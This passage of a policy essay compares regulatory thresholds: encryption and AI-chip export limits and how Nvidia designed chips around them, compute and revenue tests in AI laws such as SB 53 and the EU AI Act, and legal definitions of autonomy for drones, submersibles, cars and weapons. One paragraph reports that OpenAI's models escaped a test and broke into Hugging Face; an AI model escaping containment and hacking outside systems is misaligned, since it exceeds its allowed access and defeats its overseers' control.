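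In the early 1990s the United States let companies export mass-market software fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape therefore sold a 40-bit edition of its web browser abroad while offering Americans one with 128-bit keys. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a message from the 40-bit edition in eight days, using idle time on his institute's computers. From the end of 1996 companies could also export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation found a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine it had built for less than $250,000.

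Steel too weak for a centrifuge is still useful to a builder, but a cipher weak enough for an intelligence agency to break also exposes a foreign bank's customers to any thief with enough computers. American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors that sold stronger encryption, and researchers were challenging the licensing of encryption code in court.

In December 1998 the Wassenaar states nevertheless agreed on common limits, generally 56 bits, with 64 bits for mass-market products. The policy quickly collapsed, according to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019). The European Union abolished its controls on encryption exports between member states in 2000, and the Clinton administration then relaxed American controls on sales to the EU and several other Western countries.

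When the United States relaxed its encryption controls, it replaced limits on key length with rules based on the customer and the product. At the end of 1998 the Commerce Department began to allow exports with keys of any length to banks, insurers, health-care companies and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms, in several dozen countries. The Bureau's 2021 exception for hacking tools uses much the same list of trusted customers. In January 2000 the department let companies sell "retail" encryption of any key length to almost any country after a single technical review. It still required a licence to sell other encryption products to foreign governments.

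The 56-bit figure is still in the control list. Common ciphers now use keys of 128 bits or more, so nearly every encryption product exceeds it, and the exceptions mostly determine which exports are restricted. They depend on whether the public can buy a product in shops, what the encryption is for, and whether the customer is a government. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) continued in this direction. It adjusted the controls on telecommunications equipment that uses encryption only for its own administration and maintenance, and on ordinary servers whose encryption comes from mass-market processors or operating systems.

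Products made to satisfy the old limits remained in use after the limits ended. In 2015, security researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

### The AI chip limits of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau created entry 3A090 for advanced chips and required a licence to send them to China. A chip fell under the entry if it met both of these conditions:

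- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting all its links in both directions.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Multiplying by the number of bits makes speeds for different number formats comparable, since chips generally handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The Bureau included link speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

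The rule counted the short-number arithmetic that the 2006 formula had deliberately left out. Developers train AI models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so adjusted peak performance, which counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, barely reflects how useful a chip is for AI. The measure suited weapons simulation but not AI, the next use that worried officials, and raising or lowering the limit would not have helped.

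Nvidia's A100, a chip that many companies then used to train AI, scored just above both limits. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processor and slower links. Nvidia's published figures for it are 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a link speed of 400 GB/s. The calculation under the 2022 rule is short:

1. Processing: 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is above 4,800.
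2. Links: 400 GB/s, which is below 600.

The entry required both, so Nvidia could sell the A800 to China without a licence. It then modified its faster H100 in the same way to make the H800. The modified chips were still powerful. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

### The repair of October 2023

The Bureau took a year to respond. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the entry. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily quoted the Bureau's explanation that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training AI. The new version dropped link speed and used two quantities.

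Total processing performance (TPP) is a simpler form of the old score. It equals 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second and the 2 reflects the two operations in each step. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, excluding any silicon made with older manufacturing processes.

| Part of the entry | Covers a chip with |
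|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more |
| 3A090.a | or TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | or TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

For the A800, the 312 trillion operations amount to 156 trillion multiply-and-add steps, so TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. That is above 4,800, so the chip now needs a licence whatever its link speed. Its area is 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04, so the second line of the table would have covered it too.

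According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the Bureau added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Cutting a chip in half halves both its TPP and its area, so its density stays the same.

The repair also reintroduced a non-numerical criterion. The entry excludes chips that are "not designed or marketed" for data centres and have a TPP below 4,800, mainly to exempt graphics cards for video games. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought the TPP values gave "clear, objective criteria", and they do, but no calculation shows what a company designed a chip for.

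Nvidia responded to the 2023 limits with the H20. By its reported specifications, the chip has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of 814 square millimetres, for a density of about 2.9. Its TPP was 32 points below the 2,400 limit, and its density was too low for the rule that starts at a TPP of 1,600. Nvidia had reduced the density by switching off much of an H100's processing circuitry without shrinking the chip. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. Memory speed matters a great deal for running a finished model, but the 2023 limits did not measure it.

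This time, a chip had to lose useful performance to fall under the limit. The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance, which made it much worse for training, whereas the A800 had lost only a third of its link speed. This is closer to how the steel entry works. The 2023 limits therefore worked better against training than against the use of trained models.

### The position at the end of 2026

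In January 2026 the Bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export some chips above the 2023 limits to China. Under the official text on govinfo, it now decides case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The exporter must certify, among other things, that sales to China and Macau will not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.

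The Bureau named two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the level that requires a licence. The MI325X, at roughly 20,900, is just under the new limit. Officials seem to have set the new limit to fit these chips.

Companies in China can also use chips they never receive by renting computing time in another country. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau introduced a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. An analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the limit as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or roughly 760 H200s.

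The drafters had evidently learned from the earlier rounds. A data centre operator can't avoid the rule by dividing the chips among several buildings, because it adds together sites that are networked to work as a unit. It also covers an operator who starts serving Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Morrison Foerster advises operators to check whether their sites count as linked and to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

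Much of the rule depends on customers and uses. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion, but exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter files reports. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced. That scheme included a control on the trained parameters of some AI models. AI chip controls have thus moved partway toward rules based on customers and uses, as encryption controls did, although they still rely heavily on numbers.

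### What a company can know in advance

A numerical threshold goes out of date as the technology advances, and companies design products to fall just below it. But the calculations for the A800 needed only a data sheet, a few multiplications and a division, while Symantec and FireEye had no such method for applying the definition of intrusion software. A chip designer can do the calculation years before a factory makes the first chip, and someone else can check it. The January 2026 rule relies on such checks. Before a shipment leaves for China, an independent American laboratory must test at least a sample of the chips and confirm their specifications.

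The certainty of a published numerical limit also lets companies design around it, and it is hard to prevent that without losing the certainty. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around the limit and it still let China do AI, she would control the new chip the next day. A company that took this seriously could no longer rely on the published figures.

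In April 2025 the government similarly told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any other chip matching its memory bandwidth or link speed. Nvidia had been selling the H20 in China for about a year, and officials didn't have to amend the list first. Nvidia told investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and commitments. In July it announced that the government had promised to grant the licences after all. Neither the H20's TPP and density nor the limits in the 2023 rule had changed in those three months.

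## Do compute, cost and revenue thresholds pick out the dangerous models?

Chip controls are based on a processor's speed, while most AI laws are based on the total number of operations used to train a model. An Nvidia H200 can do about 988 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is its TPP of 15,800 divided by 16. At 40% of that speed, 50,000 of these chips would reach 10^25 operations in six days and 10^26 in about two months.

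Legislators start with such a number because the law must establish who has to test a model before the model exists. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions in SB 53, the 2025 law on the most capable AI models. It should aim for criteria that a developer can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute does well on the first two, since a developer has to plan and pay for it in advance.

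Revenue tests serve a different purpose. In July 2025 a California State Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to the bill "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and later amendments raised it to $500 million.

### The tests side by side

The 10^26 threshold entered American policy through President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report training runs above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but legislators kept the number.

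| Law or bill | Status | Who or what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which the law presumes to have "high-impact capabilities" |
| California SB 53 | In force | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties fall on their developers if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted, applies from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue |
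| S. 2938 (Senator Josh Hawley) | Bill | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the developer's revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Representative Ted Lieu) | Bill | Systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million, run by firms earning at least $500 million from them |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Developers with $500 million in revenue |

Illinois has also enacted a law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

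New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that used a $100 million cost test instead of a revenue test. That version also covered models made by distillation (training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one) if the computing cost more than $5 million.

### What goes into the total

SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change that the developer makes to an earlier model. A developer therefore can't stay under 10^26 operations by stopping the main run early and calling the rest refinement. Integer and floating-point operations count equally, and unlike the chip formula, the law does not weight them by bit length.

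Even with fine-tuning counted this way, the definition of "frontier developer" leaves out small firms that only fine-tune someone else's large model. It applies only if "the person has used, or intends to use" computing power above the threshold, as quoted on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Suppose a start-up downloads a free model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars. The resulting model is over the threshold, but the start-up is not covered because it used almost none of that computing power itself. The words "intends to use" also mean that a developer is covered as soon as it begins a large enough run.

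Judging by the summary on Congress Docket, S. 2938 has no such protection. A covered developer is anyone who designs, produces or modifies a covered system for commerce, and anyone who deploys one without taking part in the Energy Department's testing programme faces a fine of at least $1 million per day. The start-up in the example would arguably have to hand over its code and training data on request, even if any dangerous abilities in its model came from somebody else.

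The EU's law counts the cumulative compute used for training, and its recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) mention both synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies another firm's model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as training the original did. This handles the start-up problem more cleanly than either American text does.

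The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Representative Lieu's bill in the U.S. House, sets its threshold in dollars instead of computing operations. It covers any AI system "developed utilizing a quantity of computing power" that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, as determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security. "Developed" could cover more than training. DeepSeek's estimate of about $5.6 million for its V3 model included only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. A developer counting the same way might reach a much lower figure than the Secretary.

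A threshold in dollars also moves by itself. If renting an H200 costs $3 an hour and the chip runs at 40% of its peak speed, then:

1. $100 million rents the chip for about 33 million hours.
2. Each hour yields about 1.4 × 10^18 operations.
3. The total is about 4.7 × 10^25 operations, just under half of California's threshold.

If the price fell to $1.50, the same money would buy about 9.5 × 10^25 operations. As computing gets cheaper, larger models can therefore stay under a cost threshold even if the law doesn't change.

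The Kill Switch Act's revenue test is narrower than the one in California's SB 53, which counts all the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates. Under SB 53, a supermarket chain that trained a very large model would meet the threshold through its grocery sales. The bill counts only revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular system, a newly released model would have no revenue from the previous year, so its operator would owe no duties during the months when people know least about it. The bill also covers only operators that offer the system to third parties, which excludes models that a company uses only internally. It requires the Secretary to update both definitions every year, so a rule could close these gaps.

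### The 2025 control on model weights

The same number also appeared briefly on the control list. In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security created entry 4E091, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

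The entry did not cover open models, whose weights are already public. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best open one, because a foreign buyer could download an equivalent. A licence exception covered companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories, but exporters elsewhere could generally expect a refusal.

The exception for weaker closed models was sensibly drafted. It tied the control to what was already freely available, so every stronger open release would have removed some closed models from the list without an amendment. But applying it required judging which model was more powerful, which can't be settled by counting operations.

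This was never tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the Diffusion Rule was due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### Most of this year's Claude models fall below 10^26

Until recently, people outside the AI laboratories could only guess how much compute it took to train the leading models. On 4 December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave figures for Anthropic, where Jared Kaplan is chief science officer. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. SB 53 therefore does not count them as frontier models, although they are in the ordinary sense of the term.

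The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. The low number is therefore not a result of leaving out reinforcement learning.

The word "most" matters because, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to the same post, the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. If so, the threshold still covers the top of the range. Anthropic would also remain a "frontier developer" under SB 53, but that law's duties attach largely to frontier models, and the company's smaller models would remain outside them.

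Nesov's reply also shows how hard it is for outsiders to verify a compute count. Nesov had estimated that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and now thinks the real number was probably much lower. Under California's code, a threshold should be verifiable, among other qualities. A regulator with the power to demand records could check the count more reliably than a forum commenter, but would first need a reason to request the records.

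Kaplan goes further, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, and says that even a developer that put no limits on the speed of its research might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. Anthropic's spending supports this. You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Very little of that money went into the operations counted for any one model.

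On the same day, McCandlish argued for a lower legal threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic supported 10^26 FLOPs in SB 53 as a starting point but since June has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, though outsiders cannot check the comparison.

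McCandlish also blamed the compute threshold for a gap that had already appeared. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state found the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The compute threshold may not fully explain this, because SB 53 also limits the kinds of incident that developers must report. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

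### Why the same compute buys more capability each year

According to Barnett (2025), developers can make a model more capable by using more compute or more efficient algorithms. A compute threshold measures only the compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, through better algorithms or better data.

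Researchers disagree about how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. An influential 2024 estimate was about threefold a year, but its data ended in 2023 and mostly covered pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the most efficient models released from 2023 to 2025 and estimated 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

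These estimates have very different consequences for a statute. Suppose a model needs 10^26 operations today. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could match it with 10^25 after about 25 months. At sixfold this takes 15 months, at sixteenfold ten months, and at sixtyfold less than seven. Even on the slowest estimate, cutting the threshold to 10^25 would keep such a model covered for only about two years.

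The highest estimates measure how little computing someone needs to match an existing model, rather than how fast the best laboratories improve their own methods. The first measure is more relevant to a law about dangerous capabilities, because a model that can help design a weapon is no less dangerous if training it took a tenth of the computing that an earlier one needed.

Part of catching up is distillation, in which a new model learns from the answers of a stronger one that has already been through expensive training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distilling the best ones into small versions. SB 53 probably doesn't count the stronger model's training compute towards the smaller model's total, because the later changes it counts are those a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model", and a student model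 trained from scratch is a new model. The first version of New York's law had a distillation provision meant for this case.

Reinforcement learning weakens the link in another way. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives scores on an Anthropic index that combines many tests of capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than o3 at the pretraining stage but scored 137 to o3's 149. A rule based only on pretraining would have covered GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3. SB 53 avoids that error by counting reinforcement learning, but it counts each operation equally, however much capability it adds.

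Compute can also improve a model's results after training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it usually does better on hard problems when allowed to write more. A user can also run many copies at once and keep the best result. This compute isn't used for training, so it doesn't count toward a training-compute threshold. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* notes that training compute used to be a good proxy for the cost of a given result, and that reasoning models have changed this. An attacker with a model just under the threshold and a lot of compute may therefore be able to do more than an ordinary customer of a model above it.

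### Regulating the developer

If the model is the wrong thing to measure, a law can regulate the company instead. A developer-based rule would put duties on any firm with a large enough AI business and apply them to everything it builds, including small models and models it never sells. Covering unsold models matters because the strongest systems are often internal. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 on the company's own index in November, while its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Automated AI research would also happen inside the company, spread over thousands of experiments, and no single training run would need to be large.

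A company is also easier to identify than a model. Developers update models often, and lawyers can dispute whether a new version counts as a new model, but a firm's audited accounts come out once a year.

California seems to be moving in this direction. In November 2026 a state review recommended baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Taken literally, that would include a two-person firm making a chatbot, so a bill based on it would need some threshold. A bill that Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker introduced in December sets one by targeting the five fastest-moving laboratories, Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* reported. A ranking doesn't go out of date as a fixed number does, but somebody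 has to measure which laboratories are moving fastest, and the bill wouldn't cover the sixth-fastest.

Size tests miss small and new developers by design. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product to sell. A $500 million revenue test would not have covered it, however much compute it used. SB 53 puts lighter duties on developers with less revenue, but only if they train a model above 10^26 operations. The California Legislature acknowledged this gap in *California SB 53* (2025), which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

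Other measures of size would catch some of these firms. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, sets thresholds for valuation (above $10 billion), capital raised for AI (more than $1 billion) and annual AI research spending (more than $500 million), as well as for revenue, staff numbers and compute (10^26 operations). Safe Superintelligence would have met at least the valuation and capital tests. DeepSeek's $5.6 million training run suggests that a capable developer might meet none of them, though the firm's total spending was certainly far higher.

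*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group whose work shaped SB 53, was wary of general tests of a developer's size for this reason. Among tests based on cost, it preferred compute, but advised combining it with other measures. Kaplan's figures have since strengthened the case for developer-based rules by weakening the alternative, but the objection about small firms remains.

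### A threshold as a first screen

Defenders of thresholds can accept almost all of this. In their view, a threshold only needs to identify which models deserve a closer look, and capability tests then show which are dangerous. Doctors similarly use age to choose which patients to screen for cancer. S. 2938 works roughly this way, since the Energy Department would test every system above 10^26 operations.

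The defence is a good one, but most of these laws don't account for its consequence. A threshold that catches a harmless model leads only to an unnecessary test, whereas one that misses a dangerous model leaves it untested. The threshold should therefore be low enough to include many harmless models, with light duties for those that pass the test. A threshold of 10^26 is too high because it misses most of a leading developer's yearly output. Anthropic's 10^25 is better, and the EU has used that number from the start.

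The defence is weaker where a law joins its conditions with "and". California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test, so a developer can avoid them by staying below either threshold. Nvidia used the same approach to keep the A800 outside the 2022 chip rule. The 2023 revision worked better because it used "or". An AI law could likewise cover any developer that either trains a model above 10^25 operations or spends heavily on AI research. This would be harder to avoid and would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales.

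The EU's rules also allow for the threshold being wrong in either direction. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 can argue that it lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its benchmark results, its number of users and the quality of its training data. It could use that power on a distilled or unusually efficient model, if officials hear about it in time. Developers must notify the Commission only when a model meets the compute test, so for smaller models officials must rely on published benchmarks, complaints or a warning from independent scientists.

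## How have laws defined autonomy in other machines?

Compute and revenue can help a regulator choose which models to examine, but a law against loss of control must also describe a machine acting without a person. Drafters wrote such descriptions for drones, underwater craft, cars and weapons well before ChatGPT.

### Drones

The European control list, which follows Wassenaar's, once covered any unmanned aircraft with an autopilot. *Extended Export Control Rules for UAVs in the EU Enacted* (Catrain, Torres and colleagues, 2016) reports that the old entry applied to any with "an autonomous flight control and navigation capability" and to any that an operator could control beyond direct sight.

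The Wassenaar states rewrote their entry in December 2014. Under the text in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Dual-Use List* (2015), a drone must be designed for controlled flight outside the operator's "natural vision", meaning unaided sight, with or without glasses. It must also have one of the following:

- an endurance of at least one hour, calculated for still air at sea level
- an endurance of 30 minutes to just under an hour, and a design that can take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 km/h (25 knots).

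Some drones that fly themselves remained under export control after the autonomy test was removed. A technical note defines the operator as the person who "initiates or commands" the flight, which includes someone who presses a start button and walks away. Exporters now have to check only how long the drone can stay up and whether it can fly out of the operator's sight, regardless of whether software or a person is flying it.

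The official record doesn't explain why the states dropped autonomy. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2015) describes the change only as "entry rewritten". In the American rule that adopted it (Federal Register, 2015), the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the new text "limits the control". The Bureau did explain that remote-control parts had been removed from the same entry because those for smaller drones were very hard to tell apart from the control units of model aircraft.

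Autopilots had probably become just as ordinary. By 2014 a hobbyist could buy a camera drone that held its position and flew home by satellite navigation. Its autopilot met the old test, though a seller could have argued that the drone was exempt, because the entry exempted model aircraft without defining them. Under the new test, a camera drone that can fly for only 25 minutes needs no licence under this entry, however well it flies itself.

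Endurance has the usual defects of a proxy threshold. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, rates its Mavic 3 for 46 minutes of flight and winds of 12 metres per second (43.2 km/h), about 3 km/h below the gust threshold, whether or not DJI had the control list in mind. In January 2026 the Bureau stopped requiring licences to export drones in the 30-to-60-minute class to most Wassenaar members. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the Bureau acknowledged that export controls "have not kept pace" with the commercial market.

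Europe still uses the old autonomy wording for drones that can carry a sprayer holding more than 20 litres, which could spread a chemical or biological agent. An autopilot matters here only in combination with dangerous equipment. The wording still covers crop sprayers, and the 2026 American rule lets exporters send many of those to close allies under a licence exception.

### Underwater craft

The same Wassenaar list covers unmanned submersibles that operate without a cable and are designed for "deciding a course", relative to some geographical reference, "without real-time human assistance". This wording specifies both the act, choosing a course, and the kind of human help that must be absent. A survey vehicle that corrects its heading to reach a set of coordinates is choosing a course, while a float that rises and sinks to measure temperature as it drifts with the current is not.

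The entry also covers cable-free craft with an acoustic data or command link, or an optical link with a range of more than 1,000 metres. Radio fades within metres in seawater, so a craft without a cable must usually steer itself or take orders by sound or light. The three alternatives therefore cover nearly every free-swimming unmanned vehicle, including those that oceanographers use. The autonomy wording has caused fewer problems for submersibles than for aircraft, because hobbyists have not bought millions of self-steering submarines.

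A neighbouring paragraph on crewed submersibles uses "operate autonomously" differently, to mean cruising fully submerged without a snorkel or a support vessel. A submarine with two people at the controls can therefore operate autonomously in this sense. The drafters avoided confusion by defining the phrase for that paragraph alone and describing the unmanned craft in other words.

### Cars

In 2011 Nevada passed Assembly Bill 511, the first American state law on self-driving cars. It defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses "artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates" to drive itself "without the active intervention of a human operator". It defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to enable a machine "to duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings".

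The definition was too narrow because its list of components would exclude a car that navigated with cameras and stored maps but without satellite positioning. It was also too broad because it relied on the absence of human intervention. A car that keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead can run for several minutes without intervention, even though its driver has to watch the road throughout.

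In 2013, Nevada replaced the definition with Senate Bill 313, which dropped the components and covered technology that can drive the car "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". A car that a person must monitor therefore falls outside the definition. The bill also exempted driver aids, including emergency braking, parking assistance, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, unless any of them, alone or in combination, lets the car drive with nobody controlling or monitoring it. A manufacturer therefore can't build a self-driving car out of exempt parts and claim the exemption. The list of exempt products in the 2013 intrusion software entry had no such condition.

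In 2017 Nevada adopted an engineering standard, J3016 from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. The standard divides driving automation into six levels:

- At Levels 0 to 2 a person drives or supervises, and the software may give warnings, steer or control speed.
- At Level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must take over when it asks.
- At Level 4 the system can also bring the car to safety without help, though still only in certain conditions.
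- At Level 5 it can drive wherever a human driver could.

Nevada's definition of an autonomous vehicle covers Levels 3 to 5 of the SAE J3016 standard for driving automation. The standard uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system is designed to work, which might be motorways in dry weather below a given speed. Borrowing the standard gave the legislature a shared vocabulary and a much more exact account of what the human no longer does.

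Manufacturers assign the levels themselves, based on what they designed the system to do. For years Tesla classed its "Full Self-Driving" software as Level 2 because the driver had to supervise. That kept the cars outside definitions like Nevada's even while they steered themselves through city traffic. Tesla's classification followed the standard, but it depended on drivers paying attention, which many people find hard when they rarely have to intervene.

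### Weapons

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes systems that an operator can watch and override, as long as they can attack without further input. It therefore depends on whether a person has to choose the target.

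In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) object that such wording is too broad for most purposes. It covers missiles that home in on radar, systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and even landmines, all of which armies have used for decades. They suggest it could also cover a propaganda chatbot that picks people online and sends them tailored messages.

The objection is stronger against the definition alone than against the directive as a whole. The directive excludes mines and cyberspace capabilities by name. It requires senior officials to review a new autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but exempts several kinds from that review. One is a supervised system that defends a crewed ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The drafters could keep the definition short because the exemptions cover the settings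 in which autonomy worries the department less.

States have had a harder time agreeing on a definition in international talks. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, and have had reasons to prefer different definitions. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any machine then met this definition, so the ministry could say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It later softened the wording.

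In 2026 the expert group in Geneva agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapon systems. It resembles the American one but adds that the system must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood point out that an interceptor built only to destroy missiles meets this condition, because debris may fall on a town. They would ask instead whether the designers intended the weapon to be lethal. That test excludes the interceptor, but a government can influence the result through what it writes in the design documents, as carmakers can with driving automation levels.

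They also criticise the word "can", because a weapon with a broken sensor can't select targets and, under a strict reading, would fall outside the rules until someone repaired it. Their own definition adds "if properly functioning". The Wassenaar entries avoid the problem by using "designed to" and "designed for".

A definition can also assume the conclusion of the argument it is used in. Lundgren and Wood accuse the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard of this. Taddeo and Blanchard's 2022 definition describes an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states and might also be able to change the rules governing those changes. A weapon that rewrites its own rules in the field would be almost impossible to test, and the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol requires states to review whether new weapons would be lawful. Lundgren and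 Wood conclude that every weapon meeting the definition would be illegal. Their conclusion goes too far, because the definition makes rule-changing optional, and any computer changes its internal state when it updates a target's position. But their warning applies to AI statutes too. If a statute's definition of an autonomous system requires it to be uncontrollable, a developer can escape the law by asserting that its system is under control.

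Lundgren and Wood propose a basic definition to which drafters can add, as needed, the level of autonomy, the functions it applies to and the kind of target. The military breaks an attack into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. Software that follows a vehicle an officer has already identified raises fewer concerns than software that finds the vehicle and decides that it is hostile. A rule that names the function can treat the two differently even if the software is equally independent in both cases.

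### A task, a setting and a missing human act

| Definition | Task | Setting | Missing human act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar underwater entry | Deciding a course | Under water, without a cable | Real-time assistance |
| Nevada, 2013 | Driving | A motor vehicle | Active control or monitoring |
| Nevada, 2017 | The whole driving task | Conditions the system was built for | Driving and, from Level 3, watching the road |
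| US weapons directive | Selecting and engaging targets | Mostly in the exemptions | Further intervention by an operator |
| EU AI Act | None | None | Unspecified |

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", among other features. That range includes nearly every program. Recital 12 of the Act explains that AI systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interpreted this as excluding only systems that work solely with full manual human involvement, so a spam filter easily meets the autonomy criterion.

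The phrase came from the OECD, whose texts Sun and colleagues identify as the source of most regulatory definitions of AI. They cite a 2025 paper by Tomić and Štimac, who argue that the Act's definition explains the concept of AI but does not give regulators enough to apply it in practice. Tomić and Štimac would add a test based on decision models, data and an interface, which every AI system has, but none of these features measures autonomy.

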